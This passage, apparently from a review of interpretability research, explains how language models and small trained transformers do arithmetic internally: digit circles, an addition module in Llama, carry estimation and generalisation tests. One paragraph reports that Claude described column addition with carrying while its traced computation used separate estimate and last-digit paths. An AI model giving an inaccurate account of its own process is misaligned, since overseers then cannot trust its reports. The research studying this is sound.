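Circles with periods of 10 and 100 come close to representing digits, because a number's place on the first depends only on its last digit and its place on the second depends mostly on its tens digit. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for the digits directly by training a separate probe for each digit, which reads it as a position on a circle of ten. In Llama 3 8B, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers they had not seen. Probes for other bases did much worse, and a single probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

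Llama recovers a number's digits from a single token, as column addition would require, but it may not add them column by column.

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model's representations of the digits affect its answer. They gave Llama the problem 375 + 0 and moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. Across the three digits, such edits gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. That is far better than the 0.1% expected from a random replacement, but the edits are still unreliable, probably because the model also holds the number in other forms or had already passed some of the information on before the edit.

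These representations appear in more than one model. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They found no such agreement for other words and word fragments.

### An addition module in Llama

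*Arithmetic in the Wild* identified the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that combine the inputs in questions such as "what month is six months after August?" When the interval added was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

To find where the answer forms, the researchers searched for a small set of directions in the model's vectors that carries the month, the number of steps or the answer. They swapped the content of those directions between questions. For example, if October replaces April in "two months after April", the model should answer December. Swaps of the month worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The model therefore combines the month and the number of steps in that one MLP.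 Llama represents the months on a circle of twelve, but the researchers could not reliably find that circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25, so the model does not seem to use it for this step.

It computes 6 + 8 = 14 there, because August is the eighth month. When the researchers copied the activity for the answer from 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied the activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying their activity produced different numbers, so the model has not yet reduced the sum to a month at this point.

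The swaps also show where some of the model's mistakes occur. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example. But when the researchers moved the activity from such failed questions into a sum, the model produced the correct total (30 for the October question) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Swapping in a 14 also raised the score of 114, which was sometimes the model's answer. This fits the circles the researchers found, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each one. The researchers suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for such small totals.

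Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, perform most of this computation. Silencing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other neurons in that MLP instead cut it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are all among the same 28, except for one used for hours.

The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, with a length that depends on how active the neuron is, and the arrows in a group add up to point at the sum. For four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods 10 and 5 both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10 or by 5. The group with period 2 has only two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When the researchers silenced both, the model's probabilities spread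 to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected if these neurons separate odd from even.

The design of Llama's MLP may make it easier to combine the two numbers. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the vector, passes one through a curve, and then multiplies the two. In the questions about time, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one weighted sum for the starting point and the other for the number of steps. In a neuron with period 5, for example, one responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the other responds to steps of 6 or 11 hours. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both weighted sums, so this separation does not explain how the model adds there.

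The largest gap in the evidence appeared when the researchers tried to control the model's answer directly. They moved its position on every relevant circle to that of a chosen sum, but the answer changed to match only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team is based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, its account of the work. The result shows that later layers can read the circles, but at normal strength other signals probably contribute to the answer too.

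### Do the two descriptions conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that favours even results as a heuristic neuron, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* treats it as half of the group with period 2. In the second description, a neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 covers one stretch of a wave with a long period. The two descriptions therefore often apply to the same kind of neuron, but Nikankin and colleagues consider it individually and *Arithmetic in the Wild* considers it as part of a group.

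The two studies do not cover the same set of neurons, however. One counts 3,200 heuristic neurons over 16 layers of Llama3-8B, and the other counts 28 neurons in one layer of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Most likely, the 28 compute the sum and many of the heuristic neurons in later layers convert it into a token. GPT-J divides the work this way, with one set of MLP layers building the helix for the sum and another reading it. Settling the question for Llama would require a neuron-by-neuron comparison in a single model.

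The descriptions do differ on how the neurons are related. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated and say that the model combines them in no particular order. For addition, this understates how organised they are. If the 28 neurons were unrelated, their outputs would not fall into separate groups by period, and the arrows within a group would not add up to the right remainder. Unlike a list of heuristics, the circles also predict which wrong answers are most likely.

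But the circles only partly describe how language models do arithmetic. The helix omits something that matters for multiplication, and the important neurons vary between operations, so a module for addition does not explain arithmetic in general. Anthropic's researchers also found units in Claude that respond to numbers beginning with 9 or with 95, which waves describe poorly. The bag-of-heuristics account allows for these exceptions and for neurons that fail to respond when they should.

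Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. The model goes through the same stages for every sum: it copies the numbers to one place, combines them on several circles and converts the result into a token. That is more of a procedure than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. But unlike column addition, it has no step that makes the result exact, and the model gives the correct answer only if that answer has the highest total score. Kantamneni and Tegmark also warn that models of other sizes may add differently, and the models these researchers examined all date from 2024 or earlier.

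### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Language models are less consistent across problem formats than a pupil who has learned column addition and can use it for both bare sums and word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama models on the same problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of the multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

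Such gaps could arise because the model has separate machinery for each format. To check, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their importance for each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons and that the less important ones are more specialised. Once the lists included about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the neurons common to all three were nearly enough within these layers to preserve the model's performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them quickly ruined it.

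They then tried to correct problems that the model solved in code or in words but failed in symbols, by copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than a different one.

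The repair shows less than these figures suggest, because the copied activity may already have contained the answer. The successful run had solved the same problem, and the researchers copied its activity from layer 16 onwards, around where the answer starts to become readable. The experiment shows that the final stages of a symbolic sum can use an answer that the model worked out in another format, but not that the model had tried to compute the symbolic sum in the same way.

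The formats share neurons, but those neurons do not always respond to the same patterns in each format. Among the shared neurons for addition, 53.9% fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Many of the rest kept some of their families and changed others.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used a different method to study a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers, made up of 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced how the features influenced one another on a single question. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition was one of the successes.

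"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces two paths in Claude for 36 + 59, one for a rough estimate and one for the exact last digit. In the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, and neither passes a carry from one column to the next.

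The exact path depends on what the researchers call lookup table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these features hold part of the table of single-digit sums that children learn. A unit that adds up its inputs and responds when the total is high enough needs an earlier layer to recognise particular pairs of digits before it can detect a particular sum. Suppose it took the digits directly and responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, in order to detect a sum of 5. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits, so the unit's totals for these two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for the first two. The unit must then also respond to at least one of them, although neither makes 5.

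Anthropic's researchers also tested the paths in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which still has a 9 in the tens place but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. The features for a rough sum stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92, so the account does not predict every effect precisely.

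The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no visible sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active when a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, in this case 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence against simple recall of stored sums, since the same feature has the same function in text that never mentions addition. Llama similarly reuses one module for sums, months and hours.

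Claude correctly gives 27 for (4 + 5) * 3, where the sum is only part of the problem. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for such intermediate results in a small Llama model, using expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operations. For 2 + 3 × 3, the model should reach 9 before it reaches 11. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 expressions correctly, and in 63.6% of those, the intermediate result was the top-scoring token at some layer before the end. The researchers also exchanged selected parts of the vectors for the plus and times signs, which in several examples made the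 model prefer the answer that comes from doing the operations in the wrong order. This suggests that the model follows the order of operations by computing in steps, at least in many of the cases that it gets right. The results give little evidence about how it handles the nearly half of the expressions that it got wrong.

Claude's explanation of its arithmetic differs from what the researchers found. When they asked how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in that same conversation, they found the features they had seen before, for a rough sum and a last digit. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating text that describes the school method, and learned to do the addition by a separate process.

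## Do networks learn to carry?

A language model can write the answer to 36 + 59 as one token. Longer answers take several tokens, and in many models each digit is a separate token. The model writes these digits from left to right, but column addition starts at the right. The first digit it writes can therefore depend on every other column.

Changing one digit in an addition problem can change every digit of the answer. When written with six digits, the sum of 77777 and 22222 is 099999, while the sum of 77778 and 22222 is 100000. A model that starts with the leading digit must therefore work out whether the units column produces a carry before it writes anything.

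Starting with the units would make carrying much easier, because each written digit shows whether its column received a carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of language models that can fill in digits in any order, gives the example of a column whose two digits add up to 9. If the answer digit is 0, a carry came in and another goes out. If it is 9, no carry came in and none goes out. The model therefore only has to look one column to the right to find the carry it needs. A model that starts from the left hasn't written those digits yet, so it has to compute the carries internally.

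### Carrying in parallel

A network can do this without working through the columns one at a time. It can first give each column one of three marks, based only on the column's own two digits:

- If they add up to 10 or more, the column makes a carry.
- If they add up to 8 or less, the column stops any carry, because an incoming 1 brings it to 9 at most.
- If they add up to exactly 9, the column passes on whatever it receives.

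The units column receives nothing, so a total of 9 there counts as a stop. For 77778 + 22222, the marks are:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7 + 2 | 7 + 2 | 7 + 2 | 7 + 2 | 8 + 2 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Mark | pass | pass | pass | pass | make |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network then combines the marks of neighbouring columns. The result is the left mark if that is "make" or "stop", and the right mark if the left is "pass". The tens and units combine to "make", because the tens column passes on the carry from the units. Combining this with the other three columns still gives "make", so a carry leaves the ten-thousands column and the answer starts with 1. For 77777 + 22222, the units column is marked "stop", so all five columns combine to "stop" and the answer starts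 with 0.

The marks can be combined in any grouping, as long as the columns stay in order. A network can therefore join them in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on. Five columns take three rounds and sixteen take four. Chip designers use the same idea to speed up addition. This method suits transformers because they have a fixed number of layers but can process many positions at once.

### Small networks trained to add

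In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, and found that it learned only part of the carrying procedure. For a typical answer digit, the network uses only that digit's column and the two columns to its right. One head handles the two digits in the column itself, the second checks whether the next column to the right makes a carry or adds up to 9, and the third checks whether the column after that makes a carry.

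The network can therefore add 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but it can't reliably add 445 + 555, where a carry passes through two. Applied to every digit of 77778 + 22222, the rule gives 099000 instead of 100000. The network uses a somewhat different method for the first two digits of its answer, which Quirke and Barez did not work out. They predicted the weakness with longer carries from their analysis and then confirmed it in tests.

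They also used ablation to check whether the heads had different roles. Fixing the head for the column's own digits at its average activity raised the error on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. They proposed that the MLP combines the three results by memorising the right digit for each of 60 combinations, but they did not test this.

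A second layer makes a large difference. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer networks that write all the digits of a three-digit answer at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals below 10 from the rest, with 9 as a special case. The second layer's attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the 1. When Kruthoff removed that MLP, the networks still got most digits right where no carry was due, but the digits that needed a carry were usually exactly one too low.

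The networks follow the steps of the textbook procedure, but perform them for all columns at once. They reached perfect accuracy on three-digit sums, where a carry never has to pass through more than one column. They could not add six-digit numbers until Kruthoff included a few longer sums in their training.

To study longer chains of carries, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They made difficult cases, such as long chains, much more common in the training examples. With a single layer, extra examples of this kind had sped up training without removing the errors, and the five-digit network still got 12,621 sums per million wrong. With two layers, nine of the 15 networks trained only on addition made no errors in a million sums. Across all 46 networks,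 29 made fewer than ten errors per million, but one network for 14-digit numbers made 199.

The researchers derived the three-mark procedure from what they saw inside these networks, then tested whether the networks use it. They ran an automated search for the parts the procedure requires, such as components that sort columns by their marks, and found every part, in a workable order, in all 27 of the accurate networks that add. In four of these networks, they also swapped activity between sums. Swaps that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the answer digit that depended on it, and swaps that left that carry unchanged did not flip that digit.

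They also tested whether the 48 components that the search had picked out in a five-digit network were sufficient, by fixing the other 104 at their average activity. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when the 48 components were chosen at random. In a harsher test, which gave the other 104 components activity from different sums, it kept 62%.

For numbers of a fixed length, these networks come very close to a complete carry procedure. The researchers showed that the right carry reaches the answer digit, but they did not show which component picks out the column that determines that carry. In the networks for the longest numbers, they could not reliably trace where the carry comes from. The procedure they wrote down also has the marks fully combined by the equals sign, whereas the networks combine them later, close to where they write the digit that needs the result.

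Subtraction works much the same way, with borrowing in place of carrying. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, stops a borrow if the upper digit is larger, and passes the borrow on if the two are equal. Networks that do both operations use many of the same components for each. One network started with 48 components from a trained addition network. After further training, 42 of them still contributed to addition and 40 contributed to subtractions with a positive answer.

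The search also missed some attention heads used for subtraction. In a six-digit network trained on both operations, the selected components preserved only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. Restoring about ten attention heads brought it back to at least 94%. The search had missed these heads because several had the same function, so removing any one made little difference.

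### Larger carries in multiplication

When two numbers are added, a carry is either 0 or 1, but in multiplication it can be much larger. For 99 × 99, the units column gives 81, so a pupil writes 1 and carries 8. The next column gives 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so they write 0 and carry 17.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small six-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without written working. When the digits stood next to each other, the network got only 1% of answers exactly right in a single training run. With a space between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit, but they did not test this against other explanations.

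The network that reached 89% produces a vector at the space before each answer digit. Across many multiplications, the vectors for one column form a ring, and the angle around the ring tracks the incoming carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. By the last layer, the ring has disappeared and the vectors group by the digit the network is about to write.

To test whether the network uses these vectors, the researchers paired problems that had incoming carries of 5 and 10 but nearly always the same column total. They copied the vector at the space from the first problem into the second. For the thousands digit, doing this after the fifth layer changed the answer to the one implied by the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. Copying this one vector had a much weaker effect for some other columns. For example, the carry into the ten-thousands column first appears at the space before the neighbouring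 digit, and the network moves it to the right place later.

This is good evidence that the network uses something that depends on the carry, but it does not show that the network represents the carry separately, as a pupil would by writing it above the next column. Because the paired problems had the same column total, the copied vector could equally have held the total with the carry already added. Satariyan and colleagues point this out and suggest pairing problems whose column totals end in different digits.

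Most of the network's remaining errors are in the two middle digits of the answer, and the wrong digits are almost always off by one. This is consistent with the network storing the carry as an angle. With up to 31 values on one circle, neighbouring carries are close together, so a small inaccuracy can turn a carry of 17 into 18. But the network also places digits on a circle, so a small inaccuracy there would have the same effect.

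### How far ahead do language models look?

The networks described so far were trained only on arithmetic. General language models seem to take fewer columns to the right into account. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that these models base each carry on the next column only. This is enough to get the first digit of 147 + 293 right, because 4 + 9 in the tens column makes a carry whatever the units are. It is not enough for 147 + 255, because the tens column adds up to 9 and the first digit depends on 7 + 5 in the units column. A model that ignored the units would have to guess between 3 and 4.

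Baeumel and colleagues sorted three-digit sums by the carries they need and tested 100 of each kind. Two of their models got these percentages of answers right:

| Tens and units | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 99% | 100% |
| Units make a carry, tens stop it | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens make a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% |
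| Tens total 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% |

The errors occur almost entirely where the proposal predicts, but there are fewer than a strict one-column limit would produce. A model with no information about the units column would average 50% on the last two rows, however it guessed. For example, if it always assumed a carry, it would get every sum in one row right and every sum in the other wrong. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma 87%, so both models must use some information from the units column, though not reliably.

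The researchers' probe results support a weaker version of the limit. In the models that write one digit per token, a probe could read the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time while the model was writing the hundreds digit, compared with about 10% by chance. The tens digit was noticeably easier to read.

An intervention on Gemma-2-9B shows that the model uses the column to the right when it chooses a digit. While the model worked on 347 + 231, whose answer starts with 5, the researchers replaced the activity of its tens-digit neurons with their activity on 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6, which is 5 plus the carry, rose by 48.8.

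Llama-3's tokens can hold several digits, but longer answers still take several tokens, and the same weakness appears at the boundary between them. In six-digit sums, Llama-3-8B handled a carry from the first column of the second token well, but often missed a carry that started one column further right and had to pass through that first column. The 70B version showed the same pattern.

Adding more numbers makes uncertain columns more common. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so a column total of 7, 8 or 9 could produce a carry of either 0 or 1. Totals of 17 to 19 and 27 to 29 are uncertain in the same way. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model looking one column ahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. These figures assume that all column totals are equally likely. With random digits, uncertain totals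 are more common, which lowers the figures to about 95% and 85%. In their tests, the models' accuracy fell steeply as the researchers added more numbers, and with eight or more it fell below the predicted level.

### The carry as an estimate

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why information from further right helps but is unreliable. They studied how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B adds three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to a whole carry.

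For a given column, let r₁ be the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 147 + 293, Φ is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. The carry is again 1, but a slightly low estimate of Φ would round down to 0. In a sum of two numbers, Φ is always between 0.9 and 1.1 when the column to the right adds up to 9. These are the only cases in which the one-column rule cannot determine the carry.

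Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate differs from Φ by a random error with a bell-shaped distribution. If that distribution has standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, which lose a carry, and the second covers estimates that reach the next whole number, which add one. Either error makes the digit off by one. For Qwen3-4B, the best-fitting σ was about 0.05. With that value, errors are very rare when Φ is 1.5, but the chance of an error is about 2% when Φ is 0.90, 16% at 0.95 and 34% at 0.98.

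One of the model's mistakes shows how this works:

651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060

The digits in the millions column are 7, 9 and 2, which add up to 18. The digits to the right of that column form the numbers 672825, 089834 and 136401, which add up to 899060. Dividing this sum by a million gives Φ ≈ 0.899, which rounds down to a carry of 0, so the millions digit of the answer should be 8. Qwen3-4B wrote the first six digits correctly and then wrote 9, as if it had received a carry of 1. Overestimating Φ by only 0.101 would be enough to cause this error.

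Across all the sums, errors were most common when Φ was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. This supports the idea of an estimate with limited precision over a rule that ignores everything beyond the next column, because such a rule would not make errors more likely at 0.99 than at 0.91. Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five, so its estimate became much less precise as it added more numbers.

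The formula's random error, or "noise", represents inaccuracies that vary from one sum to another. The model would still give the same answer each time to the same sum, because Wen and colleagues always took its most likely next token. The formula does not explain where the inaccuracies come from.

The researchers also tried to change the carry directly by pushing individual vectors along the direction from the model's typical vector for a carry of 1 to its typical vector for a carry of 2. A push of 0.1 to 0.3 was enough to change the digit when Φ was close to 2, but it took about 0.5 when Φ was well away from 2. They report this for only four sums, but it is what one would expect if the model's choice of digit depends on a continuous quantity.

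Larger commercial models make similar mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models released by 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. They counted a mistake as a close carry error if the first wrong digit was one too high when the column to its right totaled 9, or one too low when that column totaled 10. These totals include any carry the column receives, so these are again the cases where Φ is just below or just above 1. Close carry errors made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

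The close carry errors looked largely independent of one another, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p would get all n of them right with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. A random sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 close carries. A model that gets 1% of them wrong would make at least one such error in about 17% of these sums.

### Reading the right digit from a wrong answer

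If the model's estimate is only slightly off, its internal activity may still contain enough information to recover the correct digit. Wen and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of Qwen3-4B, using examples balanced across the values each probe had to read. One probe was 94.85% accurate at reading the correct digit, and another was 98.81% accurate at reading the digit the model wrote. The 94.85% figure covers both correct and wrong answers, so it does not show how often the correct digit could be recovered after a mistake.

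The researchers tested this more directly by trying to correct the model's answers. They used one probe to read the last digit of the column's own total and another to estimate Φ. They kept the model's digit if it matched that total plus a carry allowed by the estimate of Φ, give or take 0.1. Otherwise, they replaced it with the digit the two probes implied.

The probe-based method raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. It fixed 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. The share of fully correct answers rose from 28.1% to 32.4%. The probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, so they may have done some of the calculation themselves.

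In a variation on the experiment with no tolerance around Φ, the two probes together gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column total with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. The model thus adds the digits within a column fairly reliably, and most of its errors come from the carry. In the digit position the researchers examined most closely, 93% of errors were off by one, as expected when the carry is wrong.

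### Which networks carry?

None of these studies found a network that internally follows the textbook procedure, column by column, before it writes an answer. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes to follow three-digit sums through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. The probes could read the carries from the units, tens and hundreds columns from about layer 14, and almost perfectly by layer 19. The complete sum became readable at about the same depth, but its separate digits were clearest only after layer 28, whereas a pupil who adds by columns works out the digits before reaching the complete sum.

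Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B. Probes could read almost nothing about the column total or the correct digit until layer 24 of 36, where both suddenly became readable and the estimate of Φ improved sharply. Probes cannot show that the model uses any of this information. A right-to-left calculation could in principle take place within a few layers, but neither study shows any sign of one.

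The small networks of Kruthoff and of Quirke and colleagues do carry, but in parallel. They sort columns into a few definite types and combine the results, which gives the same answers as the textbook procedure for numbers of the length they were trained on. The multiplication network is harder to classify, because it uses a quantity that depends on the carry, but its remaining errors suggest that this quantity is sometimes imprecise. When the general language models answer without written working, they only estimate the carry, so they are least reliable when the estimate falls near a whole number.

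Whether a network estimates or carries in parallel may depend partly on its training. Wen and colleagues examined one of Quirke and colleagues' addition networks at two stages. Before training ended, the network's vectors formed continuous bridges between neighbouring digits, and its errors peaked near whole values of Φ, as they do in Qwen3-4B. By the end of training, the vectors had separated into more distinct clusters.

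## Do models keep to the rules on unfamiliar problems?

Column addition works for any two whole numbers and gives the same answer in either order. The method also stays the same if ten other symbols replace the digits 0 to 9. Researchers can therefore vary the numbers, their order or the symbols and check whether a model's accuracy changes. These tests need no access to a model's internal activity, so researchers can also run them on commercial models.

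A model that fails may have no general procedure, or it may have one but carry it out unreliably. The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two. If the model has a small chance of error at each step, its accuracy should fall smoothly as the numbers get longer. If it depends on having seen similar problems, its errors should cluster on problems unlike those it has seen.

### A hole in the training examples

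Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, looked for such clusters. They say that a model reasons from cases if its answer depends on similar problems in its training examples, and from rules if it does not. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained the existing model further) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The training sums still included every number in that range, as in 50 + 12. The model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

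GPT-2 correctly answered the missing sums near the edge of the square but got those in the middle wrong. When the researchers trained it on a random 70% of the sums instead, it got all the others right, so it did not lack examples overall. The errors disappeared when they shrank the square to 10 numbers on a side, but remained when they moved the square, extended the range to 500, or rebalanced the examples so that no number or digit was rarer than others. The same pattern appeared in four other tasks, including a word problem about counting rabbits and chickens from their heads and legs.

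This is good evidence that GPT-2 had not learned column addition, which works the same way in the middle of the square as at its edge. It does not show that the model looks up similar sums, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that it does. A bag of heuristics could produce the same hole if some of its neurons respond only to particular combinations of numbers and training never adjusted them for the missing combinations.

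Hu and colleagues found holes in accuracy even in the small transformers that learn modular addition on circles. They repeated the training set-up behind the Clock and Pizza networks, with sums modulo 59, but left out a 16-by-16 square of sums. All five networks they trained had a hole. A complete rotation procedure would have none, so a network's success on randomly chosen sums does not guarantee that it would learn the same procedure from less evenly spread examples. The researchers did not examine the procedures inside these five networks.

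Larger models gave more mixed results. The researchers tested them on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 8 + 1 is written 10. The column method is the same as in ordinary addition, but such sums are rare in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues had already used base 9 in their 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?*, an early comparison of familiar tasks with altered versions. According to Hu and colleagues, language models did significantly worse on the altered versions, which suggested they were reciting common answers.

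Hu and colleagues trained three models on base-9 sums and left out a square each time:

- Llama-2-7B, starting from random weights, got 30.2% of the missing sums right, compared with 92% of unseen sums when the researchers chose them at random.
- The same model, starting from weights already trained on text, had no clear hole. Its accuracy dropped along diagonal bands, both inside and outside the square.
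- GPT-3.5, also already trained on text, got 97.5% of the missing sums right, compared with 99.98% when the unseen sums were random.

All three models answered without writing out their steps. The researchers treat the small gap in GPT-3.5's accuracy as a sign of case-based reasoning. But the square left out of its training data covered 18.5% of all the sums, and the sums in the middle were about 150 away from the nearest training example. A model that depended heavily on nearby cases should have failed on far more of the sums in the square. GPT-3.5 seems to have applied most of what it had learned to them.

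The diagonal bands in Llama's errors are also hard to explain by cases missing from the training data, since the bands extend into the region the model was trained on. Each band contains pairs of numbers with similar totals. A model that estimates carries might produce these bands, because a carry is hardest to estimate when the total is close to a round number, but the researchers did not test this.

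They then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that the base-9 sum 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. Llama again had a hole when trained on these sums. What it had learned from text had therefore helped much less with letters than with digits, although the rule was the same.

### Teaching the rule in words

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on sums with the working written out column by column, again leaving out a square of sums. The model now got many more of the missing sums right, and its remaining errors formed triangles within the square. When the missing sums were those with both numbers from 40 to 60, it could add 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48.

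To add 47 and 48, the model has to work out 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step occurs only when both numbers are in the forties and the units produce a carry, and the researchers had removed all such sums. However, 4 + 4 without a carry is common in the units column of other sums. The model solved problems when it had seen every step they required and failed on the rest.

Hu and colleagues conclude that written working does not make the model reason from rules, but their own definition allows a different conclusion. They accept that column addition requires some memorised facts, such as single-digit sums, and call a model rule-based if it needs only a limited set of facts that training can cover. With carries included, column addition needs 200 such facts. GPT-2 may have followed the column method with a few of them missing. However, it did not fill the gap by adding 1 to 8, as a pupil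 would.

The researchers then tried to teach the rule explicitly, with a method they call rule-following fine-tuning. Each training example begins with a short program that adds numbers digit by digit. The model must quote each line of the program as it uses it and write down the new value of every variable. For 59 + 13, it takes the 9 and the 3 off the ends of the two numbers, adds them to a carry of 0, writes 2, sets the carry to 1 and returns to the start of the loop.

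The researchers trained models on numbers of one to five digits and tested them on longer ones. After this training, Llama-2-7B answered 91.1% of nine-digit sums correctly, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary written working. GPT-3.5 answered more than 95% of twelve-digit sums correctly after training on only 100 examples.

Quoting the program line by line matters more than having it in the question. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the program from the question but still made the model quote each line, and it fell sharply when they removed the quoting. The remaining errors were mostly slips in simple operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of only the last one.

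Rule-following fine-tuning clearly improves accuracy on longer numbers, but Hu and colleagues did not report repeating the test with a missing square, so they did not show directly that it fixes the errors inside the square. It also puts most of the procedure in the text, so at each step the network only has to find the next line, copy some digits and add at most three small numbers. Other methods extend a network's arithmetic to longer numbers by changing its training or design instead.

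### New symbols for the digits

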